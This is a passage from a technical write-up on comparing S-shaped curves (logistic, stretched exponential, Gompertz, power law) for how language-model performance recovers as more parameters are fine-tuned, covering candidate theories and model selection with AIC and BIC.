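Two other S-curves appear in the literature. The log-normal curve is the share of a bell curve's area that lies below log N, and is symmetric like the logistic. The Gompertz curve, exp(−gN^(−h)), is steepest at 37% of its maximum. It starts more abruptly than the logistic and levels off more slowly, which makes it the mirror image of the stretched exponential.

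These S-curves can be very hard to tell apart. ByteDance Seed's *EdgeBench* (2026) fitted several of them to AI agents' scores, averaged over many tasks, against hours worked. On a 100-point scale, the typical error was 0.390 points for the logistic, 0.398 for the log-normal, 0.402 for the Gompertz and 0.404 for the stretched exponential. Only the straight line did clearly worse, at 0.717. ByteDance Seed preferred the logistic because it matched their theory of how agents make progress, but acknowledged that the data could not separate the symmetric curves. They also suggested looking for the steepest point, which would favor the Gompertz if it were near 37% and the stretched exponential if it were near 63%. Locating that point requires closely spaced measurements, which a table of six to ten values of N doesn't provide.

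### One name, several curves

The word "exponential" is ambiguous when one axis is logarithmic. Suppose a researcher converts every N to x = ln N, the natural logarithm, and then fits an exponential that levels off:

1 − c·exp(−αx) = 1 − c·exp(−α ln N) = 1 − cN^(−α)

An exponential in log N is a power law in N, which behaves very differently from an exponential in N. If a researcher reports that "the exponential lost" without saying which variable it used, readers can't tell which curve lost.

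"Logistic" has a similar problem. A logistic in N, rather than log N, can't match the headline figures from *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models*. A logistic in N that passes through 50% at 100 parameters and 95% at 10,000 gives 49% at N = 0, where PGR is zero by definition. The logistic in log N also has several names. *EdgeBench* calls it "log-sigmoid", while *Dose-Response Analysis Using R*, a guide to software for measuring how organisms respond to chemicals, calls it "log-logistic".

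"Weibull" can mean either of two curves, which the R guide lists as Weibull I and Weibull II. For a rising response, Weibull I is the Gompertz curve in log dose and Weibull II is the stretched exponential. *Optimal experimental designs for dose–response studies with continuous endpoints* uses "Weibull" for the formula that the guide labels Weibull I, while *EdgeBench* uses it for the stretched exponential. Printing the formula is therefore safer than giving only the name.

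A comparison can include the same curve under two names. *The Shape of Learning Curves* (2021), a review of how performance changes with the number of training examples, n, lists 14 formulas. One of them, MMF4, is the logistic with an adjustable floor and ceiling. Two others, WBL4, c − b·exp(−an^d), and EXP4, c − exp(−an^α + b), are both the stretched exponential. They differ only in how one constant is written, because exp(−an^α + b) equals exp(b) times exp(−an^α). Yet the review reports that WBL4 outperformed EXP4 in the most extensive study of such curves when there was enough data to fit. Since the shapes are identical, the difference must come from the fitting procedure, perhaps the starting values or the limits on the constants.

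### The logistic's two tails

The logistic behaves like a power law at both ends. To see why, divide the top and bottom of its formula by N50^k:

PGR = (N/N50)^k / (1 + (N/N50)^k)

When N is far below N50, (N/N50)^k is tiny, so the denominator is close to 1 and

PGR ≈ (N/N50)^k

This is the unbounded power law with b = k. The remaining gap is

1 − PGR = 1 / (1 + (N/N50)^k)

When N is far above N50, the 1 in the denominator hardly matters, so

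1 − PGR ≈ (N50/N)^k

This is the power-law approach with α = k. With N50 = 100 and k = 1, the lower approximation gives 1% at N = 1 (the exact value is 0.99%) and 10% at N = 10 (the exact value is 9.1%). By N = 50 the approximation has failed, giving 50% when the exact value is 33%.

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, derived the same upper tail for a logistic in log computing time. They preferred the logistic partly because a power law that levels off has no lower limit at small amounts of compute. Researchers usually discard the early points and fit such a power law only above some threshold, but a study with eight values of N has few points to discard.

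A researcher who measures only the top of a logistic will find that a power-law approach to the ceiling fits well, and one who measures only the bottom will find that an unbounded power law does. Unlike the other curves, the logistic covers both ends with a single exponent k. The stretched exponential also starts as a power law, with exponent β, but its gap to the ceiling eventually shrinks faster than any power of N. The Gompertz curve follows a power law at the top but drops much more sharply than one at the bottom.

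### The ratio of N95 to N50

Before fitting anything, a researcher can rule out some curves from two numbers, the parameter counts at which the model recovers 50% and 95% of the gap. For a saturating exponential with its ceiling at 1, PGR reaches 50% when exp(−N/τ) = 1/2, so N50 = τ ln 2. It reaches 95% when exp(−N/τ) = 1/20, so N95 = τ ln 20. Dividing one by the other removes τ:

N95/N50 = ln 20 / ln 2 ≈ 4.3

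Whatever the value of τ, an exponential approaching 1 needs 4.32 times as many parameters to reach 95% as to reach 50%. It therefore can't fit a model that recovers 50% of the gap with 100 parameters and 95% with 10,000, where the ratio is 100. Fitting the curve to the first point puts 95% at 432 parameters, and fitting it to the second gives only 3% at 100.

The other three curves that level off each have a constant that can stretch the rise. If R is the ratio N95/N50, they match it when

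- k = ln 19 / ln R for the logistic, because the ratio of recovered to remaining gap is 19 at 95%
- β = ln(ln 20 / ln 2) / ln R for the stretched exponential
- α = ln 10 / ln R for the power-law approach, because the remaining gap shrinks tenfold, from 50% to 5%

For R = 100, this gives k ≈ 0.64, β ≈ 0.32 and α = 0.5.

Where 100 parameters recover half the gap, the ratio of N95 to N50 is at least 10, because the NeurIPS study's range for N95 starts at 1,000. That is more than twice what the exponential allows. Where 100 parameters recover less than half the gap, N50 is higher and the ratio is smaller. The exponential would fit if N50 were 500 and N95 were 2,200, for example. The study's headline figures are therefore evidence against the exponential for the most easily elicited tasks, but they don't rule it out for every task.

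The test also assumes a ceiling of 1. An exponential with a ceiling of 95% can pass through both points in the example, but it nearly reaches that ceiling by N = 1,000 and then stays flat. A measurement at N = 1,000 would show whether performance levels off that early.

### Three curves through the same two points

The table below continues the example, with every curve passing through 50% at N = 100 and 95% at N = 10,000. It includes the straight line for comparison.

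| N | Logistic | Stretched exponential | Power-law approach | Straight line in log N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0% | 14.8% | −400.0% | 5.0% |
| 10 | 18.7% | 28.4% | −58.1% | 27.5% |
| 100 | 50.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| 1,000 | 81.3% | 76.3% | 84.2% | 72.5% |
| 10,000 | 95.0% | 95.0% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| 100,000 | 98.8% | 99.8% | 98.4% | 117.5% |
| N needed for 99% | 132,000 | 39,000 | 250,000 | 15,000 |

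The power-law approach is 1 − 5/√N, which is zero at N = 25 and negative below that. A measured PGR can be negative, but −58% at N = 10 would mean that training ten parameters made performance much worse, so this curve can only describe the upper part of these data. The unbounded power law also passes through both points, with a = 0.26 and b = 0.14, but it exceeds 100% from about N = 14,400.

The curves coincide at 50% and 95% recovery, but the number of parameters they predict for 99% recovery differs by a factor of more than six, so the choice of curve matters for extrapolation. That choice is hard to settle by measuring at large N, because the three curves that level off differ by only 1.4 points of PGR at N = 100,000. If the raw gap between the untrained and fully fine-tuned scores is 20 points, that difference is less than 0.3 points on the benchmark, well within the noise from a test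 set the size of GSM8K's.

At small N the differences are much larger. The stretched exponential is about 10 points above the logistic at both N = 1 and N = 10. The Gompertz curve through the same two points would be 8% at N = 10 and practically zero at N = 1. The log-normal curve stays within about 2 points of the logistic at every N in the table, so it is probably impossible to choose between those two from the data.

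The straight line is 9 points away from the logistic at N = 10 and 1,000, but coincides with it at N = 1, 100 and 10,000. Someone who tested only those last three values would find that both curves fit perfectly.

### What a narrow range of N hides

A limited range of N makes the curves look more alike than they are. In the example, the logistic rises from 19% at N = 10 to 81% at N = 1,000. With N on a log scale, a straight line joining those two points stays within 2 percentage points of the logistic. Even a hundredfold range is too narrow to show that the curve bends if it covers only the middle of the S.

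*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) fitted both a logistic curve and a straight line in the logarithm of training time to scores from reinforcement learning. Both fitted the observed range well, so the result is not evidence for or against the logistic. The straight line must eventually fail, however, because the score has a maximum. *The Shape of Learning Curves* raises the same objection to studies that found logarithmic growth in bounded scores.

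A range that covers only the top of the curve is no better for telling the candidates apart. At 3 million parameters, the minimum for standard LoRA on Llama-3.1-8B, the logistic in the example gives 99.9%, the power-law approach 99.7% and the stretched exponential 100%.

Estimates of the ceiling are especially sensitive to the range of data fitted. Khatri and colleagues followed a reinforcement learning run for 100,000 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one processor working for an hour) until its pass rate leveled off near 0.65. A power law fitted to the data from 1,500 to 50,000 GPU-hours put the ceiling at 1.0, a perfect score. Dropping the data below 5,000 GPU-hours lowered that estimate to 0.74. The logistic gave 0.645 both times. The power law gave the right ceiling only when they restricted the fit to late training, such as 30,000 to 60,000 GPU-hours.

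The tail derivation suggests why. If the true curve is close to a logistic, a power-law approach to the ceiling matches the top of the curve but not the middle. Including points from the middle changes the shape of the fitted power law and shifts its ceiling. If the ceiling also shifts when the smallest values of N are left out, the fitted curve may have the wrong shape over part of the range.

An unstable estimate of the limit can also mean that there is too little data. Hoiem, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Curves for Analysis of Deep Networks*, fitted a power law with an adjustable limit to the errors of an image classifier. They simulated 100 sets of four results each, at training sizes from 50 to 400, and fitted a curve to each set. The estimated error at a given training size was stable, but the estimate for unlimited data varied widely. The formula was good, but four points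 over an eightfold range couldn't determine where the error leveled off.

### Which values of N separate the curves

The table overstates how easy the curves are to separate, because its curves all pass through the same two points, whereas a real comparison fits each curve to all the data. Suppose the logistic is exactly right and the measurements at N = 1, 10, 100, 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 have no noise. A stretched exponential fitted to these six measurements by least squares, with β ≈ 0.44, misses them by only 1 to 4 points. A power-law approach typically misses by more than 10 points, because it can't produce the flat start. If the same grid begins at N = 100, both curves stay within 2.5 points of every measurement.

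With a raw gap of 20 points, 3 points of PGR is 0.6 points on the benchmark, about the standard error in the earlier three-seed example. Six values of N with three seeds each could therefore rule out the power-law approach but might not distinguish a logistic from a stretched exponential.

For a model like the one in the example, the grid needs at least these values:

- **N = 1 and N = 10**, to separate the logistic from the stretched exponential, the Gompertz curve and the power-law approach. Both are necessary, because the straight line is close to the logistic at 1 and to the stretched exponential at 10.
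- **N = 100 and N = 10,000**, to fix the overall position and spread of the curve.
- **N = 1,000**, where the straight line falls 9 points below the logistic, and where an exponential with a low ceiling would already have leveled off.
- **N = 100,000**, to show that PGR stops rising, which rules out the straight line and the unbounded power law.

Any leftover compute is better used on runs at N = 3 and N = 30, and on more seeds at small N, than on more points above N = 100,000. The learning rate at small N also needs careful tuning, because a rate that is too low at N = 1 and N = 10 could make a true stretched exponential look like a logistic.

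For other models, the grid should run from about a hundredth of N50 to a thousand times N50. A first pass at a few widely spaced values is enough to locate N50 roughly. When N50 is very small, part of that range falls below N = 1. In the earlier example, with an N50 of 10 and an N95 of 10,000, the stretched exponential gives 35% at N = 1 and the logistic gives 27%.

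## Why the curve might be S-shaped

Several of the candidate curves fit a handful of scores about equally well, so a theoretical reason to expect the logistic would matter a lot. An S-shape in log N has at least four possible explanations. The simplest follows arithmetically from the scores being bounded, and the most specific is an account of what each trained parameter does.

### Bounded scores on a long axis

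Suppose PGR rises from 0% for the untrained model to 100% for the fully fine-tuned one, without ever falling as N increases. A model with 7.6 billion parameters has nearly ten tenfold steps between N = 1 and full fine-tuning, which together can add at most 100 points. In the earlier example, PGR is 5% at one parameter and 95% at 10,000, so the first four steps add 90 points. That leaves 5 points for the other six, so the curve must flatten on the right.

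The curve also flattens on the left, because PGR has to approach zero as N does, and a logarithmic axis stretches the space between N = 0 and N = 1 without limit. A curve that is flat at both ends and rises in the middle bends upward at least once and downward at least once.

This argument depends on hardly anything about language models. Suppose each trained parameter added 0.1 percentage points to PGR until it reached 100% at N = 1,000. On a linear axis, PGR would rise in a straight line and then abruptly flatten. On a log axis, the same curve would look like a lopsided S, because PGR would be 0.1%, 1%, 10%, 100% and 100% at N = 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000.

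The argument applies to taught skills as well as elicited ones, and to any method of choosing which parameters to train. One should therefore expect an S-shape across many task formats and model families, whatever the mechanism. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* makes the more specific claim that a logistic curve fits in all these settings, and the bounds do not explain why that particular curve would fit.

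The lower bend may fall below N = 1, where no one can measure it. In the reinforcement learning results from Morris and colleagues, a single parameter recovered about 20% of the gap, if the lower of the two untrained scores is right. The bounds also allow more than two bends. Donoway and colleagues describe tasks with two parts, an answer format that the model learns quickly and a capability that takes longer. If the format needed only a few parameters and the capability needed thousands, PGR could rise, level off and rise again. A single smooth S suggests that the gains don't come in widely separated clumps.

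### A threshold for every question

Suppose that each question has its own threshold, and the model answers it correctly only when N is above that threshold. Suppose also that the untrained model answers 20 questions on a test correctly, and the fully fine-tuned model answers those 20 and ten more. PGR depends only on those ten. If their thresholds are 5, 18, 33, 54, 82, 122, 186, 300, 567 and 1,900, the model answers one of them correctly at N = 10, five at N = 100 and nine at N = 1,000. PGR is then 10%, 50% and 90%, close to the 9%, 50% and 91% given by the logistic N/(N + 100).

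The PGR curve is the cumulative distribution of the thresholds, so its height at each N is the share of thresholds at or below N. Each question improves in a step at its threshold, but with enough questions the steps merge into a smooth curve.

Statisticians have long used this reasoning to analyze how organisms respond to chemicals. Each organism has a tolerance, the smallest dose that affects it, and the share affected at a given dose is the share with tolerances no higher than that dose. David Finney's standard treatment assumed log-normal tolerances, which produce the log-normal curve described earlier, also known as the probit curve. Joseph Berkson argued for the logistic curve instead. *EdgeBench* credits Berkson with observing that the two curves are nearly impossible to tell apart by how well they fit data.

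Each candidate curve corresponds to a different spread of thresholds:

| Spread of thresholds | Resulting curve | One way it could arise |
|---|---|---|
| Log-logistic | Logistic in log N | Each parameter may fix a question by chance, and some questions are easier to fix than others |
| Log-normal | Probit curve | Each threshold is the product of many independent factors |
| Pareto | Power-law approach | The ability consists of many units, most of them rarely needed |
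| Exponential | Saturating exponential | Every added parameter has the same chance of fixing any question |
| Weibull | Stretched exponential | The chance per added parameter changes as N grows |
| Log-uniform | Straight line in log N | Thresholds are equally common in every tenfold step, within limits |

A Pareto distribution has a smallest possible value, which keeps the power-law approach from giving negative PGRs at small N. The earlier example, 1 − 5/√N, gives a PGR of −58% at N = 10. If it describes Pareto thresholds, the smallest threshold is 25, and PGR is zero below that. The curve then has a sharp corner at N = 25 instead of a gradual lower bend.

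The table also shows that the threshold explanation is weak, because any curve that rises from 0 to 1 can be produced exactly by some spread of thresholds. Thresholds are therefore a reason to prefer the logistic only if there is a separate reason to expect their spread to be log-logistic.

Chance could explain the curve's shape. Suppose a researcher trains randomly chosen parameters, and each has the same small probability p of fixing a given question. The probability that none of N parameters fixes it is (1 − p)^N, which is approximately exp(−pN). If p were the same for every question, PGR would be a saturating exponential. *EdgeBench* makes the same point about independent attempts at a task.

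Now let p vary between questions. If it has an exponential distribution with mean 1/c, the average of exp(−pN) over all questions is c/(c + N), and so

PGR = 1 − c/(c + N) = N/(N + c)

This is exactly the logistic with k = 1 and N50 = c, so a mixture of exponentials can produce a logistic without any underlying S-shaped process. However, the exponential distribution of p is an arbitrary choice, and other distributions give other curves. This choice also fixes N95 at 19 times N50, while the example of 50% at 100 parameters and 95% at 10,000 needs a ratio of 100.

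A question may also not have one fixed threshold. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) studied five sizes of the Pythia models, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten random initializations of each. Some abilities appeared suddenly and at random points in pretraining, when the model learned the attention patterns the task required (which earlier tokens to draw on). The split between successful and failed runs that Zhao and colleagues reported could appear at a scale well below that where most runs succeeded.

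The Pythia result is about when abilities appear during pretraining, and the split between runs is about a model's total size. If chance plays a similar role when N varies, a question has a different threshold in every run. The derivation still works, because averaging over questions and runs gives a cumulative distribution. But the width of the curve then reflects chance variation between runs as well as differences between questions.

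### Discrete units and power laws

The Pareto row of the table has the most theory behind it. In 2023, Michaud and colleagues proposed the Quantization Model, in which a network's ability consists of discrete units, or quanta, that the network either has or lacks. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat, 2026) extends the idea and proposes that the time a network takes to acquire a unit is proportional to the unit's difficulty, given what the network already knows, divided by the share of examples that need it.

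A power law follows in three steps:

1. Rank the units from most to least needed, and suppose that the share of examples needing the unit of rank r falls as r^(−(1+α)).
2. Suppose that the network acquires them in that order and has the first K.
3. The remaining loss is the sum of the shares of all the missing units, which falls approximately as K^(−α).

With α = 0.5, the first unit covers 38% of the total, the first ten 76%, the first hundred 92% and the first thousand 98%. When K is large, multiplying it by ten divides the uncovered share by about 3.2.

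To turn this into a PGR curve, we must assume that the number of units grows in proportion to N. If each unit took ten trained parameters, PGR would be zero below N = 10, 38% at 10, 76% at 100 and 92% at 1,000. PGR would approach 100% as a power law but would have no gradual start, so the basic theory explains the top of an S better than the bottom.

The curve may start gradually if many questions need several units at once. Minniti and colleagues trained a network on 32 tasks, each of which combined one unit of its own with one shared between tasks. On the task they highlighted, the loss fell to a plateau when the network learned the task's own unit, then fell again when it learned the shared one. A test that gives no partial credit would register only the second drop. If a question needs three independent units, and the model has each with probability 10%, 50% or 90%, it answers correctly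 with probability 0.1%, 12.5% or 73%. Needing several units therefore reduces accuracy by a much larger factor at the bottom of the curve than at the top, which makes the S lopsided.

Minniti and colleagues also showed how sharp steps produce a smooth average. They trained a network on 64 small logic tasks that came up with different frequencies. The loss on each task collapsed suddenly and at a different time, and the network generally learned the more frequent tasks sooner. The weighted average loss fell smoothly, over a period 22.6 times as long as the typical collapse.

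However, the horizontal axis in those experiments is training time, and the network was learning new computations, whereas elicitation is supposed to use existing ones. The theory applies to elicitation only if gaining access to an existing computation is also all-or-nothing, and if training more parameters gives access to more computations in order of usefulness.

### Ability that rises with log N

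Item response theory, the statistics behind many standardized tests, replaces the sharp threshold with a gradual one. The chance that a test-taker answers an item correctly depends on the difference between the test-taker's ability θ and the item's difficulty d:

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−λ(θ − d)))

The constant λ, called the discrimination, controls how quickly the chance rises with ability. Suppose that fine-tuning raises a model's ability in proportion to the logarithm of N, so that θ = b ln N. Substituting this into the formula gives

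P = 1 / (1 + e^(λd) N^(−λb)) = N^k / (N^k + N50^k)

with k = λb and N50 = e^(d/b). Every item then follows a logistic in log N exactly, and harder items have a larger N50. If λ is very large, the chance jumps from 0 to 1 at N50, and each item has a sharp threshold again.

Researchers have applied similar models to the total size of language models. Cai, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models*, modelled ability as a linear function of features such as model size, with a separate starting level for each model family. They modelled the expected benchmark score as a logistic function of ability, above a floor for guessing (25% on questions with four options). Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, also fitted logistic curves in the logarithm of total size. Size had such a strong effect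 that abilities estimated from benchmark scores alone were mostly proxies for it. These results make it more plausible that ability rises with log N, but they come from comparing whole models of different sizes, not from training more parameters within one model.

The average score may not follow a logistic curve even if every item does. The two items in the table below have the same steepness, k = 1, but one has an N50 of 10 and the other 1,000.

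| N | Easier item | Harder item | Average | Logistic with N50 = 100, k = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.1% | 0.1% | 4.6% | 1.0% |
| 10 | 50.0% | 1.0% | 25.5% | 9.1% |
| 100 | 90.9% | 9.1% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| 1,000 | 99.0% | 50.0% | 74.5% | 90.9% |
| 10,000 | 99.9% | 90.9% | 95.4% | 99.0% |

From N = 10 to N = 1,000, the average score rises by 49 points and the single logistic by 82. *EdgeBench* gives a formula that explains the difference. The slope of a logistic on a log axis is proportional to P(1 − P). If P̄ is the average score, the mean of P(1 − P) over items is P̄(1 − P̄) minus the variance of P between items. At N = 100, P̄(1 − P̄) is 0.25 and the variance is 0.167, so the mean is 0.083. The average curve is therefore a third as steep as the single logistic at that point.

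The average is not a logistic curve either. In a logistic, the ratio of recovered to remaining gap would rise by the same factor with each tenfold increase in N, but here it rises 2.9-fold from N = 100 to N = 1,000 and 7.1-fold from N = 1,000 to N = 10,000.

With many items and a bell-shaped spread of log N50, the average is much closer to a logistic, but with a smaller k. If every item has k = 1 and the spread has a standard deviation of one tenfold step, the average has a k of about 0.57. A fitted k of 0.6 could therefore mean that items improve gradually and are about equally hard, or that they improve steeply and differ widely in difficulty, and the average score isn't enough to tell which.

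This explanation is a nearly circular argument for the logistic, because it assumes a logistic curve for each item. Some versions of item response theory assume a cumulative normal curve instead, and the same substitution then gives the probit curve. The logistic is a good choice for scoring exams because, if all items have the same discrimination, the number of correct answers contains all the test's information about ability. However, this advantage has no bearing on what fine-tuning does to a model.

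The formula also gives every item a zero chance of being answered correctly at N = 0, although an untrained model often gets an item right in some of its attempts. A realistic version would need a separate floor for each item.

### Trained parameters as an address

*Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* offers its own explanation, which it calls a simplified picture. In this picture, each trained parameter "serves as an encoding mechanism for accessing task-specific knowledge". On this view, the model already has the knowledge, and the trained parameters store something like its address. The abstract presents this picture as helping to explain the logistic fit, but it does not derive the logistic function or list the assumptions a derivation would need.

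In a simple version of the idea, choosing one of 1,024 possible ways to respond takes 10 bits, because 2^10 = 1,024. Donoway and colleagues use a similar model, in which one well-chosen example can rule out all but one of many hypotheses about what a task requires.

Suppose a question needs B bits of address and each trained parameter supplies s usable bits. The model can then answer the question once the number of trained parameters, N, reaches B/s. Each question again has a threshold, and PGR is the cumulative distribution of B/s over the questions. This account explains what the thresholds mean, but it doesn't determine their distribution, so it doesn't determine the shape of the curve.

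This explanation makes predictions that a bare list of thresholds does not. Halving the usable bits per parameter should double every threshold, which moves the curve to the right without changing its shape. Teaching should also look different from elicitation. Suppose a model must learn 1,000 arbitrary facts, each one of 10,000 possibilities. Each fact takes 13.3 bits, so at two usable bits per parameter, all 1,000 take about 6,600 parameters. PGR would rise in proportion to N and stop abruptly at 100%, like the ramp described earlier. The rule for an answer format, by contrast, takes the same few bits however many questions there are.

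*Bits That Count* reports that elicitation requires orders of magnitude less information than teaching to reach comparable performance. This picture predicts a difference in that direction. But the result is about the information a model extracts from its training data, so it does not show that the curve in N has the predicted shape.

Counting bits alone, though, greatly underestimates how many parameters elicitation needs. A single 16-bit parameter has 65,536 settings, enough to choose among that many ways of responding, and 13 such parameters hold 208 bits. If storage were the only limit, the curve would often level off after a handful of parameters. Most settings presumably do nothing useful, and training has to find the ones that do.

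The usable bits may be a small fraction of the stored ones, but unless someone measures that fraction separately, it can be adjusted to fit almost any position of the curve. Donoway and colleagues define a measure of the information absorbed per trained parameter, based on what they call excess description length, which could help estimate the fraction. Pure bit counting also can't explain why 32-bit parameters beat 16-bit ones at equal total storage in the results from Morris and colleagues.

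Donoway and colleagues derive a slow start followed by saturation, but as a function of the number of training examples, not the number of trained parameters. In one of their toy models, a task involves several concepts, and the learner can't generalize until it has seen an example of each. With 100 concepts and examples drawn at random, that takes about 520 examples on average. Progress speeds up as coverage nears completion and then slows down. They say they chose the formulas in their toy models for mathematical convenience.

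### What would favor the logistic

*EdgeBench* gives an argument that leads specifically to the logistic. It treats a task as a network of small pieces, in which solved pieces help the agent solve the others. If the pieces are well enough connected, the rate of progress is proportional to the solved share times the unsolved share. Only a logistic curve grows this way. The horizontal axis becomes logarithmic if harder pieces take exponentially more searching to reach.

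*EdgeBench* presents evidence that progress builds on itself. It compared one continuous 12-hour run with six independent two-hour attempts on each of 17 tasks. The continuous run scored 43.0 on average, and the best of the six attempts averaged 36.1.

This argument doesn't transfer easily to trained parameters. The agent keeps its earlier work as time passes, but each value of N has its own training run, which starts from the untrained model. The run with 1,000 parameters doesn't build on the run with 100, so if recovering some questions helps to recover the rest as N grows, it would have to be through a different mechanism.

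Among the four explanations for trained parameters, none picks out the logistic without assuming it or something equivalent. More information would have to come from individual questions. A researcher could put the model's parameters in one random order and train the first one, the first three, the first ten and so on, so that each set contains all the smaller ones. Recording several sampled answers to every question at each N, and repeating the whole sweep with other random orders, would allow three checks:

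- **Sharp or gradual change.** If a question goes from almost always wrong to almost always right within one step of N, thresholds describe it well. If its success rate climbs over several tenfold steps of a single sweep, item response theory does better.
- **Prediction from the untrained model.** If N50 reflects difficulty, questions that the untrained model sometimes gets right should generally have lower values of N50 than questions it never gets right.
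- **The spread of thresholds.** A log-logistic spread would support the logistic directly.

The last check needs more questions for some rival curves than for others. If the thresholds really are log-logistic and a researcher knows each one exactly, about 20 questions would, on average, make the data 20 times as probable under the logistic as under the best-fitting stretched exponential or Gompertz curve. Reaching the same ratio against the log-normal would take about 200 questions. On GSM8K, a gap of 20 points contains about 260 questions, so even that comparison is possible in principle.

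Those numbers are a best case, because no one can locate a threshold below N = 1, and other thresholds are known only to within one step of the grid. Much of the evidence also comes from the few questions that switch on very early or very late. In an average score, a question that switches on at N = 50,000 looks the same as one that the model got wrong by chance at N = 10,000, but tracking each question across runs can separate them.

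*Effective Reasoning Chains Reduce Intrinsic Dimensionality* (2026) comes close to the required design. It compares how many trained parameters a model needs to reach a given accuracy with different ways of writing out solutions to math problems. It uses LoRA adapters of 20 sizes for Gemma 3 1B and 30 sizes for Gemma 3 4B, evenly spaced in log N. A record of which test questions each adapter answered correctly would give a rough threshold for every question whose threshold is above LoRA's minimum size. However, the paper lists only one learning rate for each model, chosen from preliminary runs at full capacity. If that rate was too low for the smallest adapters, some thresholds would appear higher than they are.

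## Fitting the curves and comparing them with AIC and BIC

None of the theoretical explanations singles out the logistic, so the evidence for it has to come from the data. To compare the candidate curves, a researcher chooses a noise model, fits each curve's constants, counts them, computes AIC and BIC, and then inspects the residuals (the gaps between the measurements and the fitted curve).

Lower-case n is the number of data points, and N is still the number of trained parameters. Capital K is the number of fitted constants. Most textbooks write this as k, but here k is already the steepness of the logistic.

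K also doesn't depend on the size of the language model. A logistic fitted to results from N = 1 to N = 1,000,000 has the same two or three constants throughout. Applying AIC to the networks themselves is harder. Chen, Wornell and Bu (2024), in *Gibbs-Based Information Criteria and the Over-Parameterized Regime*, note that the classical forms of AIC and BIC do not predict double descent, in which a network's error on new data falls once it has more than enough parameters to fit its training data. This doesn't affect a comparison between simple curves.

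### Choosing a noise model

The likelihood, L, is the probability (or probability density) of the measured scores if a given curve is right. Calculating it requires a noise model, which describes how measured scores scatter around the true curve.

The simplest choice is to assume Gaussian noise on PGR with the same spread at every N. The best-fitting curve is then the one with the smallest residual sum of squares (RSS), so ordinary least squares is enough. The weakness of assuming equal spread is that scores are likely to be noisier at small N, which is also where the curves differ most. With enough repeated runs to estimate a standard error at each N, the researcher can divide each residual by its standard error before squaring it, so that noisy points count for less.

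The alternative is to model the number of correct answers. If the test has m questions and the model answers y of them correctly, the binomial log-likelihood of one run is

ln L = y ln p + (m − y) ln(1 − p) + a constant

Here p is the score that the curve predicts, which equals the untrained score plus PGR times the gap. The binomial model needs no separate constant for the noise, because p and m determine the spread. It also rules out impossible predictions. In the earlier example, the power-law approach gave a PGR of −400% at N = 1, which is a score of −20% if the untrained model scores 60% and the fully fine-tuned one 80%. With Gaussian noise, that prediction would only count as a very bad fit.

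However, binomial noise covers only the randomness in answering individual questions, and scores also vary between training runs. At a score of 76% on the 1,319 questions of GSM8K, the binomial standard error is 1.2 points. If the standard deviation between seeds is 2 points, the true variance is about 3.9 times the binomial variance, and differences in 2 ln L are about 3.9 times too large. Kenneth Burnham and David Anderson, whose *Model Selection and Multimodel Inference* (2002) is the standard handbook on AIC, recommend dividing 2 ln L by an estimate of this ratio, which would reduce an apparent difference of 12 to about 3.

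The binomial can also overstate the noise. Suppose a model takes a test of 1,000 questions and always gets 700 right and 100 wrong, with a 50% chance on each of the other 200. Its average score is 80%, so the binomial gives a standard deviation of 12.6 questions. The actual standard deviation is 7.1, because only the 200 uncertain questions vary between attempts. Repeated runs are the safest way to estimate the noise under either model.

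Neither model works if runs at the same N either succeed or fail, as in the earlier example of runs that recover either 10% or 90% of the gap. Zhao and colleagues found that such splits can persist with a continuous loss instead of accuracy, so changing the metric may not help. Labeling each run a success or a failure and fitting the curves to the probability of success is better in this case.

AIC and BIC values can be compared only if all the curves are fitted to the same data on the same scale. This matters most for the power law, because researchers often fit it as a straight line on logarithmic axes. Mistaking 1% for 2% then counts as much as mistaking 45% for 90%, and the RSS is in different units from that of a logistic fitted to PGR directly. Leaving out the smallest N for only one curve also makes the values incomparable. Converting every score to PGR with the same two reference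 scores doesn't affect the comparison, because it changes every AIC by the same amount.

### Finding the best fit

Most of these curves have no formula for the best constants, so software starts from a guess and improves it step by step. It can stop where every small change makes the fit worse, even though a much better fit exists elsewhere. The remedy is to start from many guesses, for example with N50 at every power of ten from 0.1 to a million and k at 0.3, 1 and 3, and to keep the best result. Searching over the logarithms of N50 and τ keeps both positive and makes the search easier.

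When a curve has only two constants, a researcher can try every combination on a fine grid. Two hundred values of each make 40,000 combinations, which a laptop can check in well under a second. The saturating exponential needs only a search over τ, because a formula gives the best ceiling A for any given τ.

Poor fitting can determine which curve comes out ahead in a comparison, as it probably did for the two versions of the stretched exponential in *The Shape of Learning Curves*. If the search for one curve stops at an RSS 20% above the true minimum, that curve's AIC will be 1.8 too high with ten data points and 9.1 too high with fifty. Anyone reporting a comparison should therefore say how many starting points they used and whether several of them led to the same answer.

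### A fixed or a fitted ceiling

PGR is 100% at full fine-tuning by definition, which is a good reason to fix the ceiling at 1. But the runs with few trained parameters may level off above 100% if full fine-tuning was poorly tuned, as may have happened with the 103% calculated from the results of Morris and colleagues, or below 100% if the training set is too large for a small adapter.

A wrong ceiling can also favor the wrong curve. Suppose the true curve is a stretched exponential, but a lucky run makes the fully fine-tuned score too high by 3% of the gap. Measured PGR then levels off at about 97%. A stretched exponential with its ceiling fixed at 1 quickly rises past that level, while a logistic approaches 1 more slowly and so stays closer to the data. The logistic therefore gains an advantage from the error in the ceiling rather than from the shape of the rise.

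Fitting the ceiling avoids this problem but adds a constant that the data may barely determine. *Practical Scaling Laws* (2026) fitted a formula that includes a limiting value to the losses of several sets of models, then resampled the data to see how much each constant varied. For results from Chinchilla, a 2022 DeepMind study of language-model training, the estimated limit was 1.459, with a 95% interval from 0.422 to 1.879. On CIFAR-100, a set of small images, the interval was much narrower, from 0.453 to 0.681. AIC adds the same penalty for each constant however well the data determine it, so the penalty does not show when a fitted ceiling is nearly arbitrary.

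A compromise is to fit the raw scores, estimate the floor and ceiling as part of the fit, and include the untrained and fully fine-tuned scores in the data. Including these reference scores keeps the estimated floor and ceiling near their measured values while allowing for noise in the measurements. This works only for curves that level off.

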